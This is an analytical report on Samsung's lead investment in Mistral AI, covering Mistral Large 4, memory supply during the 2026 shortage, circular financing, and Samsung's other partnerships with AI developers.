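### Mistral Large 4

The September announcement named Mistral Large without specifying a version. The flagship at the time was Large 3. Mistral previewed its successor, Large 4, on 6 October and released the weights on 29 October. Large 4 reads text and images and has about a trillion parameters, of which it uses about 52 billion at a time, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

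Several features of Large 4 suit a customer like Samsung. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, lists technical drawings and chip design among the uses Mistral is aiming at. Mistral worked with engineering and manufacturing companies to train the model, but did not name Samsung as one of them. They used the same software environment that Mistral sells to customers as Forge, its product for customising models. Mistral's documentation calls Large 4 the leading open-weight model for manufacturing, but its main published comparisons cover other subjects, such as coding, cybersecurity, finance and law.

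On general tests Large 4 is some way behind the best models. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, compares scores on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models:

| Model | Weights | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 32 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open | 30 |
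| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 26 |

Large 4 does better at programming. It scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long coding tasks, up from 28% at the preview three weeks earlier. That put it just ahead of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, at 40%. But the Chinese company Moonshot was preparing to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had scored 67%.

Samsung would have no trouble running the model. The standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, Cornelißen reports, and a compressed one runs on four. Eight processors are too many for most offices, but Samsung is installing tens of thousands.

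The licence lets most industrial users run Large 4 internally and train it further without paying Mistral, whatever their revenue. Companies that sell access to hosted models, or have an affiliate that does, need a separate licence for commercial use. This could affect Samsung, whose affiliate Samsung SDS sells cloud and AI services. Whether Samsung would need the separate licence depends on what SDS offers and whether it counts as an affiliate under the licence terms. A direct agreement with Mistral would settle the question.

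Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral also offers Large 4 as protection against losing access to closed models. But a customer with its own copy has to install improvements itself, and a plant that has tested one version carefully may be slow to replace it.

No results from Samsung's chip plants were public by early December. Three months is a short time for a project of this kind, so the lack of results is only weak evidence of success or failure.

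### Did Samsung need Mistral?

Samsung already had its own language models, Gauss, introduced in 2023, and Gauss2, introduced in November 2024. When it introduced Gauss2, Samsung said that about 60% of the software developers in its phone and appliance division were using the related coding assistant. Gauss came from Samsung Research, which serves the consumer side of the company. Adapting a model to chip plants takes different data and specialists, but Samsung clearly knew how to train a language model and run it internally.

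Samsung's work with Nvidia overlaps with the Mistral project even more. In October 2025 the two companies announced an "AI factory" for Samsung's chip operations, a computing system with more than 50,000 of Nvidia's processors. It includes a digital twin, a detailed software copy of a plant that tracks the real one, to detect anomalies and plan operations. Nvidia also reported a twentyfold speed-up in the software that corrects chip patterns for the distortion caused when light prints them on a wafer. Samsung plans to expand the system over several years across memory, logic, foundry and packaging, according to I-Connect007's *Samsung Teams With NVIDIA to Lead the Transformation of Global Intelligent Manufacturing*.

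That covers much of the defect prediction and process optimisation promised in the Mistral partnership. Nvidia said Samsung was also using its Nemotron datasets, which developers use to fine-tune language models, so Samsung had probably begun fine-tuning them too. Mistral's most likely contribution is therefore a better language model for engineers to use alongside the image, sensor and simulation tools Samsung was already building.

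SK Group, the parent of SK hynix, announced a similar Nvidia system on the same day as Samsung, also with more than 50,000 processors. Nvidia (2025) described plans for digital twins of SK hynix's plants and AI that speeds up simulations of chip manufacturing. A memory maker can evidently pursue factory AI on this scale without leading an investment in a language-model company.

Samsung also had other open-weight models to choose from. The Chinese models that rank above Mistral's on the Artificial Analysis index can also run on a private network. Samsung may not want a Chinese model near its process data or chips meant for American customers, though neither company has given this as a reason. If Samsung ruled them out, Mistral's position looks much stronger. In the comparison Mistral published alongside the Large 4 weights, Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Beam 1.0, an open-weight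 model from the American company Reflection AI, scored 3%. Mistral chose which tests to publish, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously.

장 suggests another reason is that Samsung competes less with Mistral than with some Korean AI companies. Samsung and the internet company Naver worked together on an AI chip called Mach until 2024, when they stopped, reportedly after disagreeing about the product's competitiveness and where to sell it. This is a weak argument for Mistral, because the disagreement concerned a chip that both companies hoped to use commercially, and a contract to adapt a language model might not have caused the same trouble.

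Samsung did not have to buy shares to use Mistral's models. Mistral (2025) released Large 3 under a permissive licence in December 2025. For nine months before the deal, Samsung could have downloaded the model and trained it on factory data without telling Mistral. Some of Mistral's other open-weight models are covered by its *Modified MIT License*, which excludes companies with monthly revenue above $20 million, including Samsung. To use those models, Samsung would need to buy a different licence, but it would not need to buy shares in Mistral.

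The best reply is that the harder work comes after downloading the weights. Samsung still has to clean decades of records, choose the training examples, build tests that catch dangerous mistakes and connect the model to old factory software. Mistral sells help with this work, and it had experience of semiconductor problems from its partnership with ASML. In May 2026 it also bought Emmi, a company that develops AI models of physical processes. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) describes how such models can replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation. This is closer to process optimisation than anything a language model does alone.

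An industry source told 장 that the partnership made most sense as a way for Samsung to improve its own staff's AI skills. If that is the aim, Mistral's help will become less valuable as Samsung's engineers learn to do the work themselves.

A shareholder may also get more attention than an ordinary customer. Mistral has many other large customers and a limited number of engineers who can do this work. Samsung might get those engineers sooner, see new models earlier, or persuade Mistral to train its next model on more chipmaking tasks. These advantages are plausible, but the companies haven't announced any such priority, and Samsung could have asked for all of them in a service contract.

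Unlike a normal service contract, shares give Samsung part of the profit if Mistral uses what it learns in the plants to build products for other manufacturers. With a stake of 4.8%, the most that €1 billion could have bought, Samsung would gain €4.80 from every €100 that such products added to Mistral's value. That is poor compensation for helping a competitor improve its yields, and an exclusivity clause would protect Samsung much better. The factory project gives Samsung good reasons to hire Mistral, but much weaker reasons to buy its shares.

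## Whether the stake helps Samsung sell memory or Mistral obtain it

Korean reporters also cite the chip trade as a reason for the investment. 박 describes the deal as an exchange in which Samsung supplies chips for Mistral's growing infrastructure and gets AI for its own plants. Kwon lists HBM, data-centre chips and foundry work among the possible sales. Mistral would benefit from a secure supply. In July the German report *Scale-up-Finanzierung* (2026) suggested that Samsung could make it easier for Mistral to get the fast memory that AI systems need.

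This explanation works only if three things are true:

1. Mistral will need a lot of memory.
2. Mistral decides whose memory it uses.
3. Owning shares changes who gets memory, or who wins the order.

The stake might help Mistral a little with memory supply, but it does very little for Samsung's sales. Mistral will need a lot of memory by its own standards but very little by Samsung's, and Nvidia chooses most of that memory. Samsung could also already sell all the memory it made at the time it invested.

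### Mistral's data centres

Mistral used to rent all its computing power. To start building its own, it borrowed $830 million from seven banks in March 2026, its first debt, according to The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026). The loan helps pay for 13,800 Nvidia GB300 accelerators at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. (An accelerator is a processor built for AI work. Nvidia's are graphics processing units, or GPUs.)

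Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, calls the loan Europe's first limited-recourse financing of GPUs. In a limited-recourse loan, the lenders rely mainly on the project's income and equipment for repayment and have only a restricted claim on the borrower's other assets. Linklaters says the site brings Mistral's capacity to 44 megawatts, and that Mistral wants 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027. Mistral's target for 2030 is one gigawatt, almost 23 times its current capacity.

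Mensch has put the cost of a gigawatt at roughly $50 billion, according to The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*. That is about 14 times the Series D, so Mistral needs other funding to build it. One source is advance sales. In August, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM, ASML and the French state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts made commitments of around five years, with no early exit, to buy future capacity. Mistral did not publish the amounts, prices or delivery dates, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gigawatt these orders would fill.

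Microsoft is probably a bigger customer. On 21 July it reached what Microsoft and Mistral (2026) called a multibillion-dollar agreement to use part of Mistral's European capacity. Mistral will add thousands of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs, and customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, will be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres. Dastin's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* reported that Microsoft took no new stake in Mistral in the deal and that Mensch declined to give specifics.

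Microsoft's promise may also help Mistral borrow. SemiAnalysis, an AI hardware research firm, finds that lenders have almost no interest in GPU projects unless one of the largest cloud companies backs a five-year deal. Mistral got its first loan, of $830 million, without a publicly known commitment of this kind, but that is a small part of what it plans to spend.

Mistral will not order the hardware for all the computing power it uses. It is also a client of Nebius, a cloud company backed by Nvidia, according to National Technology News' *Microsoft inks Nebius deal for AI computing power worth initial $17bn*. Nebius buys the machines for the computing power that Mistral rents from it.

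Mistral's need for memory will grow quickly if the company can pay for its plans, but most of the data centres that would hold the memory have not been built yet.

### Who chooses the memory

HBM passes through several companies before it reaches a data centre. Samsung makes the stacks and sends samples to a processor designer such as Nvidia, which tests whether they are fast, cool and reliable enough. If they pass, the designer orders stacks in bulk. A packaging company, usually Taiwan's TSMC, mounts them next to the processor to form a single component. Nvidia then sells the finished accelerator, generally through a server maker, to customers like Mistral.

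Samsung's customer list fits this pattern. In June, its managers discussed plans for its key HBM clients, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google, all of which design processors, according to *Samsung HBM Strategy* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. Samsung had begun shipping HBM4, its newest generation in mass production, in February. Wccftech's *Samsung Preps For Mass Production On Next-Gen HBM4 Memory in 2026* names Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's MI400 as likely uses for it.

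The Vera Rubin GPUs in Mistral's data centres may therefore contain Samsung memory. If they do, it will be because Samsung's HBM4 passed Nvidia's tests and Samsung and Nvidia agreed a price. Mistral can't specify Samsung memory when it orders GPUs.

Nvidia also installs the main memory for the Grace central processors that come with GB300 GPUs. That leaves Mistral to choose the memory in its ordinary servers and the solid-state drives that hold training data and copies of its models. Samsung sells both, and Mistral could ask its server supplier to use them. But this would be a much smaller sale than the HBM that the Korean reports put first.

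Mistral would have far more say over its memory if it designed its own chip, because it would then choose both the HBM supplier and the foundry. Samsung could sell it both memory and chip manufacturing. Anthropic is taking this route, and *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) describes a chip for running trained models, with Samsung reported as the manufacturer.

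Mensch told CNBC, in an interview that NDTV reported, that "owning the chips may come". He thought it should happen at some point because it could make models much cheaper to run. For now, he said, Mistral relies on Nvidia and is "testing a few things here and there". A new AI chip usually takes at least two years to go from first design to mass production. Even if Mistral started today, Samsung would not get large orders until about 2029, and Mistral could still give the work to TSMC.

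A developer can also contract for memory directly and have its suppliers build it into their machines, but only if it needs very large volumes. OpenAI does, and Samsung is a memory partner in its Stargate data-centre project.

In April, after Mensch visited Samsung's Hwaseong campus, The Korea Times quoted an industry official who compared the visit with Samsung's recent talks with Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive. The official seemed to think Mistral wanted something similar. The comparison is misleading because AMD designs accelerators and buys HBM to put in them, while Mistral buys accelerators with the HBM already inside.

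### The 2026 memory shortage

Samsung invested in Mistral during a severe memory shortage. From January to September 2026, the average price of its memory was about 3.7 times the 2025 average, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026), an article on Samsung's quarterly report. Its memory lines ran all the available time. Memory revenue reached 336.3 trillion won in those nine months, compared with 104.1 trillion won in all of 2025.

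Little of the growth came from selling more memory. Monthly revenue was about 4.3 times as high as in 2025. If prices were 3.7 times as high, the quantity sold rose by only about a sixth.

In late October, Samsung told investors that it had already sold all the HBM it would make in 2027, at the prices it wanted, and that customers kept asking for more. It expected memory to stay scarce in 2028 as well (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*).

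*삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (권, 2026) details Samsung's two reasons for such a long shortage. Factories take so long to build that money spent in 2027 will add little output in 2028. The next generations of HBM also use larger chips with more layers of metal wiring, so each wafer yields less memory. HBM and ordinary server memory compete for the same production capacity, so more HBM for Nvidia means less of the memory that Mistral might buy for itself.

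Samsung's forecast is in its own interest, since customers who expect a long shortage will sign long contracts at high prices. But its HBM is already sold out and its production lines are full, which shows that it did not need to look for customers in September.

Big buyers have dealt with the shortage by signing long-term contracts. By late July, Samsung had five-year supply agreements with five large data-centre customers and was close to signing five more, according to *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026). Fortune (2026) guessed that the first five were Amazon, Google, Meta, Oracle and Microsoft. By October, Samsung had signed ten customers and was negotiating with another ten, now including makers of phones, cars and network equipment. It aims to commit 60% to 70% of its 2030 capacity to such contracts.

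Samsung has not said that these agreements involve buying shares in its customers. Customers usually secure a multi-year supply of memory by committing to buy it for that period.

### Which side gains from the tie

Suppose Samsung can make 100 units of memory a month and has orders for 120. If Mistral orders one more, orders rise to 121, but Samsung still sells 100 at the same price. If Samsung gives Mistral priority, another customer gets one unit less. If it also gives Mistral a discount, Samsung earns less than before.

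In a memory shortage, Mistral gains from any special treatment, while Samsung gains nothing or loses a little. The usual Korean explanation is the reverse, that Samsung invested to win a customer. That would make sense for a company with spare capacity, which Samsung did not have.

Mistral could still benefit from the stake. Its orders are small enough for Samsung to fill easily, while a missing shipment of server memory could delay one of Mistral's sites for months. A small buyer whose chief executive can call the head of Samsung's chip division is probably better off than one that has to go through a distributor. That access would help with servers and storage but not with GPUs, which Mistral has to get from Nvidia, another of its shareholders.

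If Samsung promised to supply Mistral with memory, it may have asked for something in return, such as better terms on its shares. Nothing is publicly known about such a trade. Investors who buy new shares in the same round normally pay the same price, so a hidden discount is less likely. Samsung could have received other rights instead.

### If the shortage ends

A better argument for Samsung is that it may need customers after 2028, so it could make sense to win their goodwill now. Memory is a cyclical business. High prices lead manufacturers to build factories, the factories start up at around the same time, and prices collapse. Investors have begun to worry about this. After Samsung's record results in July, its shares were flat or slightly lower because investors doubted that such high margins could last, according to S&P Global (2026). The Irish Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage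 worsening* (2026) reported that the shares fell after another record quarter in October.

How much the stake helps Samsung sell memory depends on what ends the shortage. If it ends because manufacturers build enough factories while AI companies continue to expand, Samsung would have to compete with SK hynix and Micron for every order, and a friendly customer would have some value. Even so, a shareholder with 5% or less can't make Mistral buy anything, and Mistral's other shareholders would have good reason to object if the company paid Samsung more than the market price.

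The shortage could also end because AI companies cut their spending, and the stake would then give Samsung almost no protection. Mistral would probably cancel data centres just when Samsung needed the orders, and Samsung's shares in Mistral would lose value at the same time.

A supply contract with fixed quantities would protect Samsung better in both cases, provided the customer could still pay. Samsung is already signing such contracts with companies much larger than Mistral.

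### How much memory one Mistral site needs

Nvidia fits each GB300 GPU with 288 gigabytes of HBM. The memory in the Bruyères-le-Châtel accelerators therefore comes to:

13,800 GPUs × 288 GB = 3.97 million GB

Memory makers keep their HBM contract prices private, but at an illustrative $20 per gigabyte, the HBM for the whole site would cost about $79 million, or roughly 0.11 trillion won. That would add 0.03% to Samsung's memory revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was 336.3 trillion won, and equals about two hours of sales.

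The $830 million bank loan provides a check that doesn't depend on the assumed price of HBM. HBM would have to cost $209 per gigabyte to use up the loan, and that would leave nothing for the processors. Even if Samsung received the entire loan, it would amount to about 1.1 trillion won, or 0.33% of the nine-month revenue, which is less than one day's sales.

Mistral's later plans are larger. The table below uses the same ratio of 13,800 GPUs to 44 megawatts, the same memory per GPU and the same $20 price, and assumes Samsung supplies every stack.

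| Mistral's capacity | GPUs | HBM | Cost at $20 per GB | Compared with Samsung's memory revenue, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 MW (now) | 13,800 | 4 million GB | $79 million | 0.03% |
| 200 MW (target for end of 2027) | about 63,000 | 18 million GB | $360 million | 0.14% |
| 1 GW (target for 2030) | about 314,000 | 90 million GB | $1.8 billion | 0.7% |

The ratio is rough, because some of the 44 megawatts may power other equipment, and future accelerators may carry more memory. The estimate also leaves out server memory and storage. On the much more generous assumption that a fifth of Mensch's $50 billion for a gigawatt goes to Samsung for memory of all kinds, Samsung would receive $10 billion over several years. That total is about 4% of its memory revenue over nine months.

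Samsung would also get part of this business without owning shares. In the third quarter it had 38.3% by value of the market for DRAM, the type of memory that HBM is made from, and it believes its share of HBM has reached the same level. If Mistral's GPUs contain an average mix of suppliers, about 38% of their HBM already comes from Samsung. The stake could add to sales only by raising that percentage, but Nvidia decides how much HBM in its GPUs comes from each supplier.

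If Samsung put in €1 billion, it spent about three times what all the HBM for Mistral's 200-megawatt target would cost at $20 per gigabyte. Samsung keeps the shares, but the investment would be a very expensive way to win memory orders.

Mistral's most valuable order for Samsung would probably be to manufacture a chip of Mistral's own, because Samsung's foundry needs the business more than its memory lines do. 권 reports that stock analysts estimate the foundry still loses money. But its need for orders is shrinking too, as Samsung expects demand for its more advanced processes (8 nanometres and below) to exceed capacity.

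### Circular financing

Some investors worry about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products, so part of the money returns to the supplier.

Suppose a chip company invests €100 in a start-up, which spends the €100 on chips that cost €30 to make. The chip company reports €100 of sales and €70 of gross profit, but its cash has fallen by €30, because the €100 it invested came back as sales and it spent €30 on production. In exchange, it holds shares it bought for €100. This is a good investment if the start-up does well. If the start-up fails, the chip company has lost €30 on a deal that looked like strong demand, and investors who bought the chip company's own shares may have paid too much.

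Much of this debate is about Nvidia. *Nvidia's Chip Round-Trip Deals*, by Peers, describes how the company invests in start-ups that buy its chips and then rents the same chips back. One is Lambda, a cloud company. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia agreed to rent 10,000 GPUs from Lambda for about $1.3 billion over four years, and another 8,000 for $200 million. Nvidia thus became Lambda's largest customer, as well as its largest supplier and a shareholder.

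Nvidia has the same three ties to Mistral. It owns shares in the company, sells it accelerators and, according to Gide, Mistral's law firm for the loan, will have access to capacity at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Nvidia may pass that capacity on to other users, since it had earlier announced that Mistral planned to offer computing power through DGX Cloud Lepton, a marketplace where developers rent GPUs.

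Several of Mistral's other backers also have more than one role. ASML is a shareholder and a buyer of future capacity, so The Next Web warns that its order is weaker evidence of demand than an unrelated customer's would be. BNP Paribas and Bpifrance are shareholders and lenders. HSBC is a customer and a lender, and Microsoft is a customer and a shareholder.

The standard reply is that circular financing does no harm if outside customers ultimately pay for the computing. Companies have long lent money to their customers or bought shares in them, and a start-up with real users can pay its suppliers from its revenue. Mistral has many paying customers that are not investors. Microsoft has its own cloud customers to serve and would have little reason to spend billions on capacity just to support a small shareholding.

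The shortage makes the reply stronger, because Nvidia and Samsung don't need to finance customers to clear their stock when other buyers are waiting. If Mistral had never ordered its 13,800 GPUs, Nvidia could probably have sold them to someone else. The reply will be weaker once supply catches up with demand, since a supplier with unsold chips has a much stronger reason to fund its own customers.

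Samsung's investment is a much weaker example of circular financing than Nvidia's. The loan to Mistral is about $60,000 per GPU, and each GPU holds $5,760 worth of HBM at $20 per gigabyte. If Mistral spent €100 of Samsung's money on GPUs at that price, less than €10 would go on HBM, and Samsung, with a 38% market share, would get back about €3.70. Nvidia would receive most of the rest. The loan probably doesn't cover the full cost of the GPUs, in which case Samsung would get back even less.

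### No supply contract by December 2026

Neither Samsung nor Mistral had announced a contract for memory or other chips by early December 2026. The summary of Samsung's September statement covers AI for its chip operations and its lead investment, but not supply. Both companies would have had reason to announce a contract to supply Mistral with scarce memory at the Élysée, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that they had not signed one by then.

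Samsung's third-quarter report is less informative. Samsung's five largest customers were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, and the Asian distributors Hong Kong Techtronics and Supreme Electronics. Mistral buys far too little to be among them. The report also includes a $16.5 billion foundry contract with Tesla and multi-year memory contracts with several unnamed customers. Mistral could in theory be one of the unnamed customers, but Samsung described the ten it had signed by October as large, and at 44 megawatts Mistral is not a large buyer of memory.

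## Samsung's other AI partnerships and its chip strategy

Mistral was the third prominent language model developer to form a tie with Samsung in less than a year, after OpenAI in October 2025 and Anthropic in May 2026. The three ties differ a good deal, partly because "Samsung" can mean two companies. Samsung Electronics, which makes chips and devices, invested in Mistral. Samsung SDS is a separate listed company that builds and runs computer systems for businesses, many of them in the Samsung group. Samsung Electronics is its largest shareholder, with just over a fifth of the shares, but does not own the shares that SDS buys in other companies.

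| Date and developer | Samsung company | Form and amount | What Samsung gets | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, OpenAI | Electronics | Letter of intent, no shares | A potentially huge memory customer | Memory for its data centres |
| October 2025, OpenAI | SDS | Reseller agreement and letter of intent, no shares | ChatGPT to sell, data-centre work | A sales channel in South Korea |
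| May 2026, Anthropic | Electronics | Shares in the Series H, amount undisclosed | A tiny stake, contact with a possible foundry customer | Money, contact with a maker of scarce chips |
| July 2026, Anthropic | SDS | Business partnership; shares worth about 89 billion won by November | Claude to use and sell | A sales channel in South Korea |
| September 2026, Mistral | Electronics | Lead investor in the Series D, amount undisclosed | AI for its chip plants, a small stake | Money, a demanding industrial customer |

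### OpenAI

On 1 October 2025, four Samsung companies announced a letter of intent with OpenAI about Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. Samsung (2025) projected that OpenAI would need up to 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month, and said that Samsung Electronics would help supply them. By common estimates, that was about 40% of the world's DRAM output at the time.

The figure was a forecast, and a letter of intent does not oblige OpenAI to buy anything. SK hynix also signed one, according to Reuters' *Stargate Deepens Samsung-OpenAI Partnership* (2025), so the two companies were still competing for the same orders. OpenAI also planned to work with them on two data centres in South Korea, which had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States.

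SDS got business that could start sooner. It became a reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise and would help design and run Stargate data centres. The other two signatories, Samsung C&T and Samsung Heavy Industries, agreed to explore floating data centres, which need no land and cost less to cool but are hard to build.

Samsung acted as a supplier to OpenAI, which could be its biggest memory customer, and did not announce any purchase of OpenAI shares.

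### Anthropic and its plan for a chip

Samsung bought shares in Anthropic's Series H round, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May 2026. Four investment firms led the round, which raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron joined as its three "strategic infrastructure partners", but Anthropic did not publish how much each had invested. At that valuation, $1 billion would have bought about 0.1% of Anthropic. The same sum would buy a stake in Mistral about 40 times as large, because Mistral's valuation is much lower.

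The world's three largest memory makers all took part, so the investment gave Samsung no obvious lead over its rivals. Samsung may have joined mainly to avoid being the only one left out.

Micron announced both an investment in Anthropic and an agreement to supply it with memory and storage products, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Micron, Anthropic sign AI infrastructure supply agreement* (2026). Korean reporters expected a similar exchange between Samsung and Mistral, but the two companies announced no supply contract. Its absence is more telling because Micron had announced its deal only eleven weeks earlier.

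Lee points out in *Samsung, SK hynix back Anthropic in $65B round* that Samsung, unlike Micron and SK hynix, also designs and manufactures logic chips. Lee expected Samsung's investment to help it win a deal to design or manufacture Anthropic's own AI chip.

Reports of such a deal followed, but they disagree about how far it had got:

- On 3 July, 박 (2026), in *앤스로픽, 삼성전자 2나노 검토…AI 칩 생산 논의*, relayed a story from The Information, an American technology news site. It described early talks about Samsung's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced. (The name is a label for a generation of technology and no longer measures any part of the chip.)
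- On 14 July, Zafar (2026), in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*, passed on a report that Samsung had already secured the contract.
- On 6 August, after Anthropic had made its chip project official, 조 (2026), in *앤스로픽도 AI칩 직접 만든다…삼성전자 2나노 수주 '촉각'*, still described the order as one that Samsung might win.

The August account is the safest to rely on because it is the latest of the three and came after Anthropic's announcement. A contract signed in mid-July would also be hard to reconcile with the question still being open three weeks later.

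An order from Anthropic would probably matter far more to Samsung than anything Mistral could buy. In May, Anthropic listed new agreements for up to ten gigawatts of computing capacity, half from Amazon and half from Google and Broadcom, a chip designer, while Mistral had 44 megawatts. Samsung also benefits from Anthropic's growth without owning shares, because Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, are both among Samsung's five largest customers.

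### Samsung SDS and the group's AI programme

SDS works with Anthropic mainly as a distributor. The two companies signed their partnership in San Francisco on 24 July 2026. SDS supplies Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to 20 Samsung companies and 70,000 people, and plans to use that experience to sell Claude to other businesses (이, 2026, *삼성SDS, 앤트로픽과 기업용 AI 공략…삼성 20개사·7만명에 '클로드' 공급*). The partners will also look for joint projects and train specialists (이데일리, 2026, *삼성SDS, 앤스로픽과 손잡고 '클로드' 확산…국내 엔터프라이즈 AI 시장 공략 강화*).

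최 (2026), in *삼성SDS·앤트로픽, 전략적 파트너십…'클로드' 기반 엔터프라이즈 AI 사업 확대*, calls SDS the first Korean company to enter a business partnership with Anthropic. That can only be true in a narrow sense, such as selling Claude to other companies, because SK Telecom, a sister company of SK hynix, invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023 and agreed to work with it on a language model for telecoms companies.

Samsung SDS continued to work with American AI developers when Samsung Electronics chose Mistral. On the morning of 8 September, hours before news of the Mistral round reached South Korea, SDS said it would expand its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic (The Korea Herald, *Samsung SDS to expand partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic to drive AI transformation*, 2026). A week later, it became the first Korean company to reach the Select Tier of Anthropic's partner network (Jung, *Samsung SDS becomes Anthropic’s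 first Korean Select partner*, 2026).

In November, *삼성SDS, 앤스로픽 주주 됐다…890억 지분 확보* (서, 2026) reported that SDS had acquired about 89 billion won of Anthropic shares before Anthropic's planned Nasdaq listing. At the Series H valuation, that is less than 0.01% of the company. If Samsung Electronics put €1 billion into Mistral, its investment was more than 17 times the value of SDS's holding.

The Claude contract fits a change of policy across the Samsung group. Lee Jae-yong called in 2026 for AI in every kind of work, including research, production, marketing and support. In June the group made this official as an "AI great transformation" covering all its companies, 박 reports. Three years earlier, Samsung Electronics had banned generative AI tools.

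Samsung wants AI in every job, so it has reason to use several suppliers. Much office work can run on a closed model in an outside data centre, provided the contract protects the data. Google's Gemini models run many of the AI features on Samsung's phones. Chip plants are the hardest case because their process data has to stay in-house, and Samsung has given that work to Mistral.

### SK hynix's ties to AI developers

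SK hynix has similar ties to AI companies. Like Samsung, it signed a letter of intent with OpenAI and bought shares in Anthropic's Series H. Chey Tae-won, chairman of its parent, SK Group, said in July that Anthropic had also asked SK hynix to help supply chips for its chip project (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic seeks SK Hynix supply for AI chips, SK chair says*). *From models to chips* (Yu, 2026) reports that the request covered early design planning as well as the purchase of key components.

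SK hynix does not run an advanced foundry, so another company would have to manufacture the processor. Anthropic could give that work to Samsung and still buy its HBM from SK hynix. Samsung hopes to sell foundry services and memory together, but in that case it would win only the foundry order.

The clearest difference between Samsung and SK hynix is that only Samsung has invested in Mistral. SK hynix is pursuing AI for its plants with Nvidia, and its ties to language-model developers mainly involve selling chips.

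### Memory and foundry

*[종합] 삼성, 佛 미스트랄 AI에 지분 투자…‘AI 동맹’ 넓혀 반도체 제조 혁신* (권, 2026) describes Samsung's strategy as a "two-way AI alliance". AI developers buy Samsung's memory, logic chips and foundry services, and Samsung uses their models in its research and factories. Selling to them currently matters far more to Samsung than using their models, and nearly all of those sales are memory.

Samsung's position in memory has recovered quickly. In early 2025, SK hynix overtook it in DRAM revenue for the first time, mostly because SK hynix was selling far more HBM to Nvidia. Counterpoint Research, a market research company, put Samsung's share of HBM at 17% in the second quarter of that year, against 62% for SK hynix and 21% for Micron. By autumn 2026, Samsung estimated that its share had reached about 38%. It may not have measured this the same way as Counterpoint, but its HBM sales also grew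 sharply in the third quarter, according to 정 (2026), in *'반도체의 힘' 삼성전자, 영업익 99% 책임…스마트폰·가전 적자 '극과 극'*.

Samsung's share of the whole DRAM market rose from 34.0% in 2025 to 39.4% in the first half of 2026 (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 상반기 R&D·시설투자 55조 '역대 최대'…폰 메모리값은 3배로*). The company's next report gave 38.3%, so the rise had at least paused.

HBM also connects Samsung's memory business to its foundry. An HBM stack rests on a base die, a chip that controls the flow of data between the memory and the processor. For HBM4, Samsung makes this chip in its own foundry on a 4-nanometre process, while TSMC makes SK hynix's. This lets Samsung adjust the memory and the base die together and gives its foundry extra work, but a problem in the foundry could also delay the memory.

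Samsung's foundry business is much weaker than its memory business. TrendForce, another market research company, estimated that TSMC had about 70% of the foundry market in 2025 and Samsung about 7%. Samsung's best-known new foundry customer is the carmaker Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 that runs to 2033. Lee reports that Samsung expects to make Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips in Taylor, Texas, from 2027. Samsung also makes a chip for Groq, whose technology Nvidia sells for running trained models.

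The Tesla contract is small compared with Samsung's memory sales but large for its foundry. It is worth about 22 trillion won in total, roughly what the memory business took in every 18 days between January and September 2026. It averages about 2.6 trillion won a year over its full term. In those nine months, the chip division had about 20 trillion won in revenue outside memory, from the foundry and from logic chips it designs itself. At that rate, Tesla's orders would be worth about a tenth of the division's annual revenue outside memory.

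AI developers that design their own chips could be just as valuable, because Samsung could sell them manufacturing and packaging as well as memory. Martindale lists Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Google as companies that did this before Anthropic. The potential for these extra sales is a good reason for Samsung to stay close to Anthropic and OpenAI, but it applies much less to Mistral, which has no chip of its own.

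Samsung can also reach AI developers through the companies that design chips for them. In July, 이데일리 carried a headline about a $200 billion AI collaboration between Samsung Electronics and Broadcom. Broadcom works with Google on the processors that Anthropic will use. If much of that sum becomes chip orders, the collaboration will be worth far more to Samsung than any of its stakes in AI developers.

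### Chip profits and phone losses

In the third quarter of 2026, the chip division earned an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won, or 99.1% of Samsung Electronics' total of 107.4 trillion won. The division's revenue was 147.1 trillion won, giving it an operating margin of about 72%.

Samsung's consumer business lost money for the second quarter in a row. Phones and network equipment lost 600 billion won, and the business that includes televisions and household appliances lost 200 billion won, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실*. A year earlier, phones and networks made a profit of 3.6 trillion won, according to 남궁 (2026), in *[삼성전자 3분기 실적] MX, 폴더블로 적자폭 축소…연말 성수기 수익성 방어 '총력'*.

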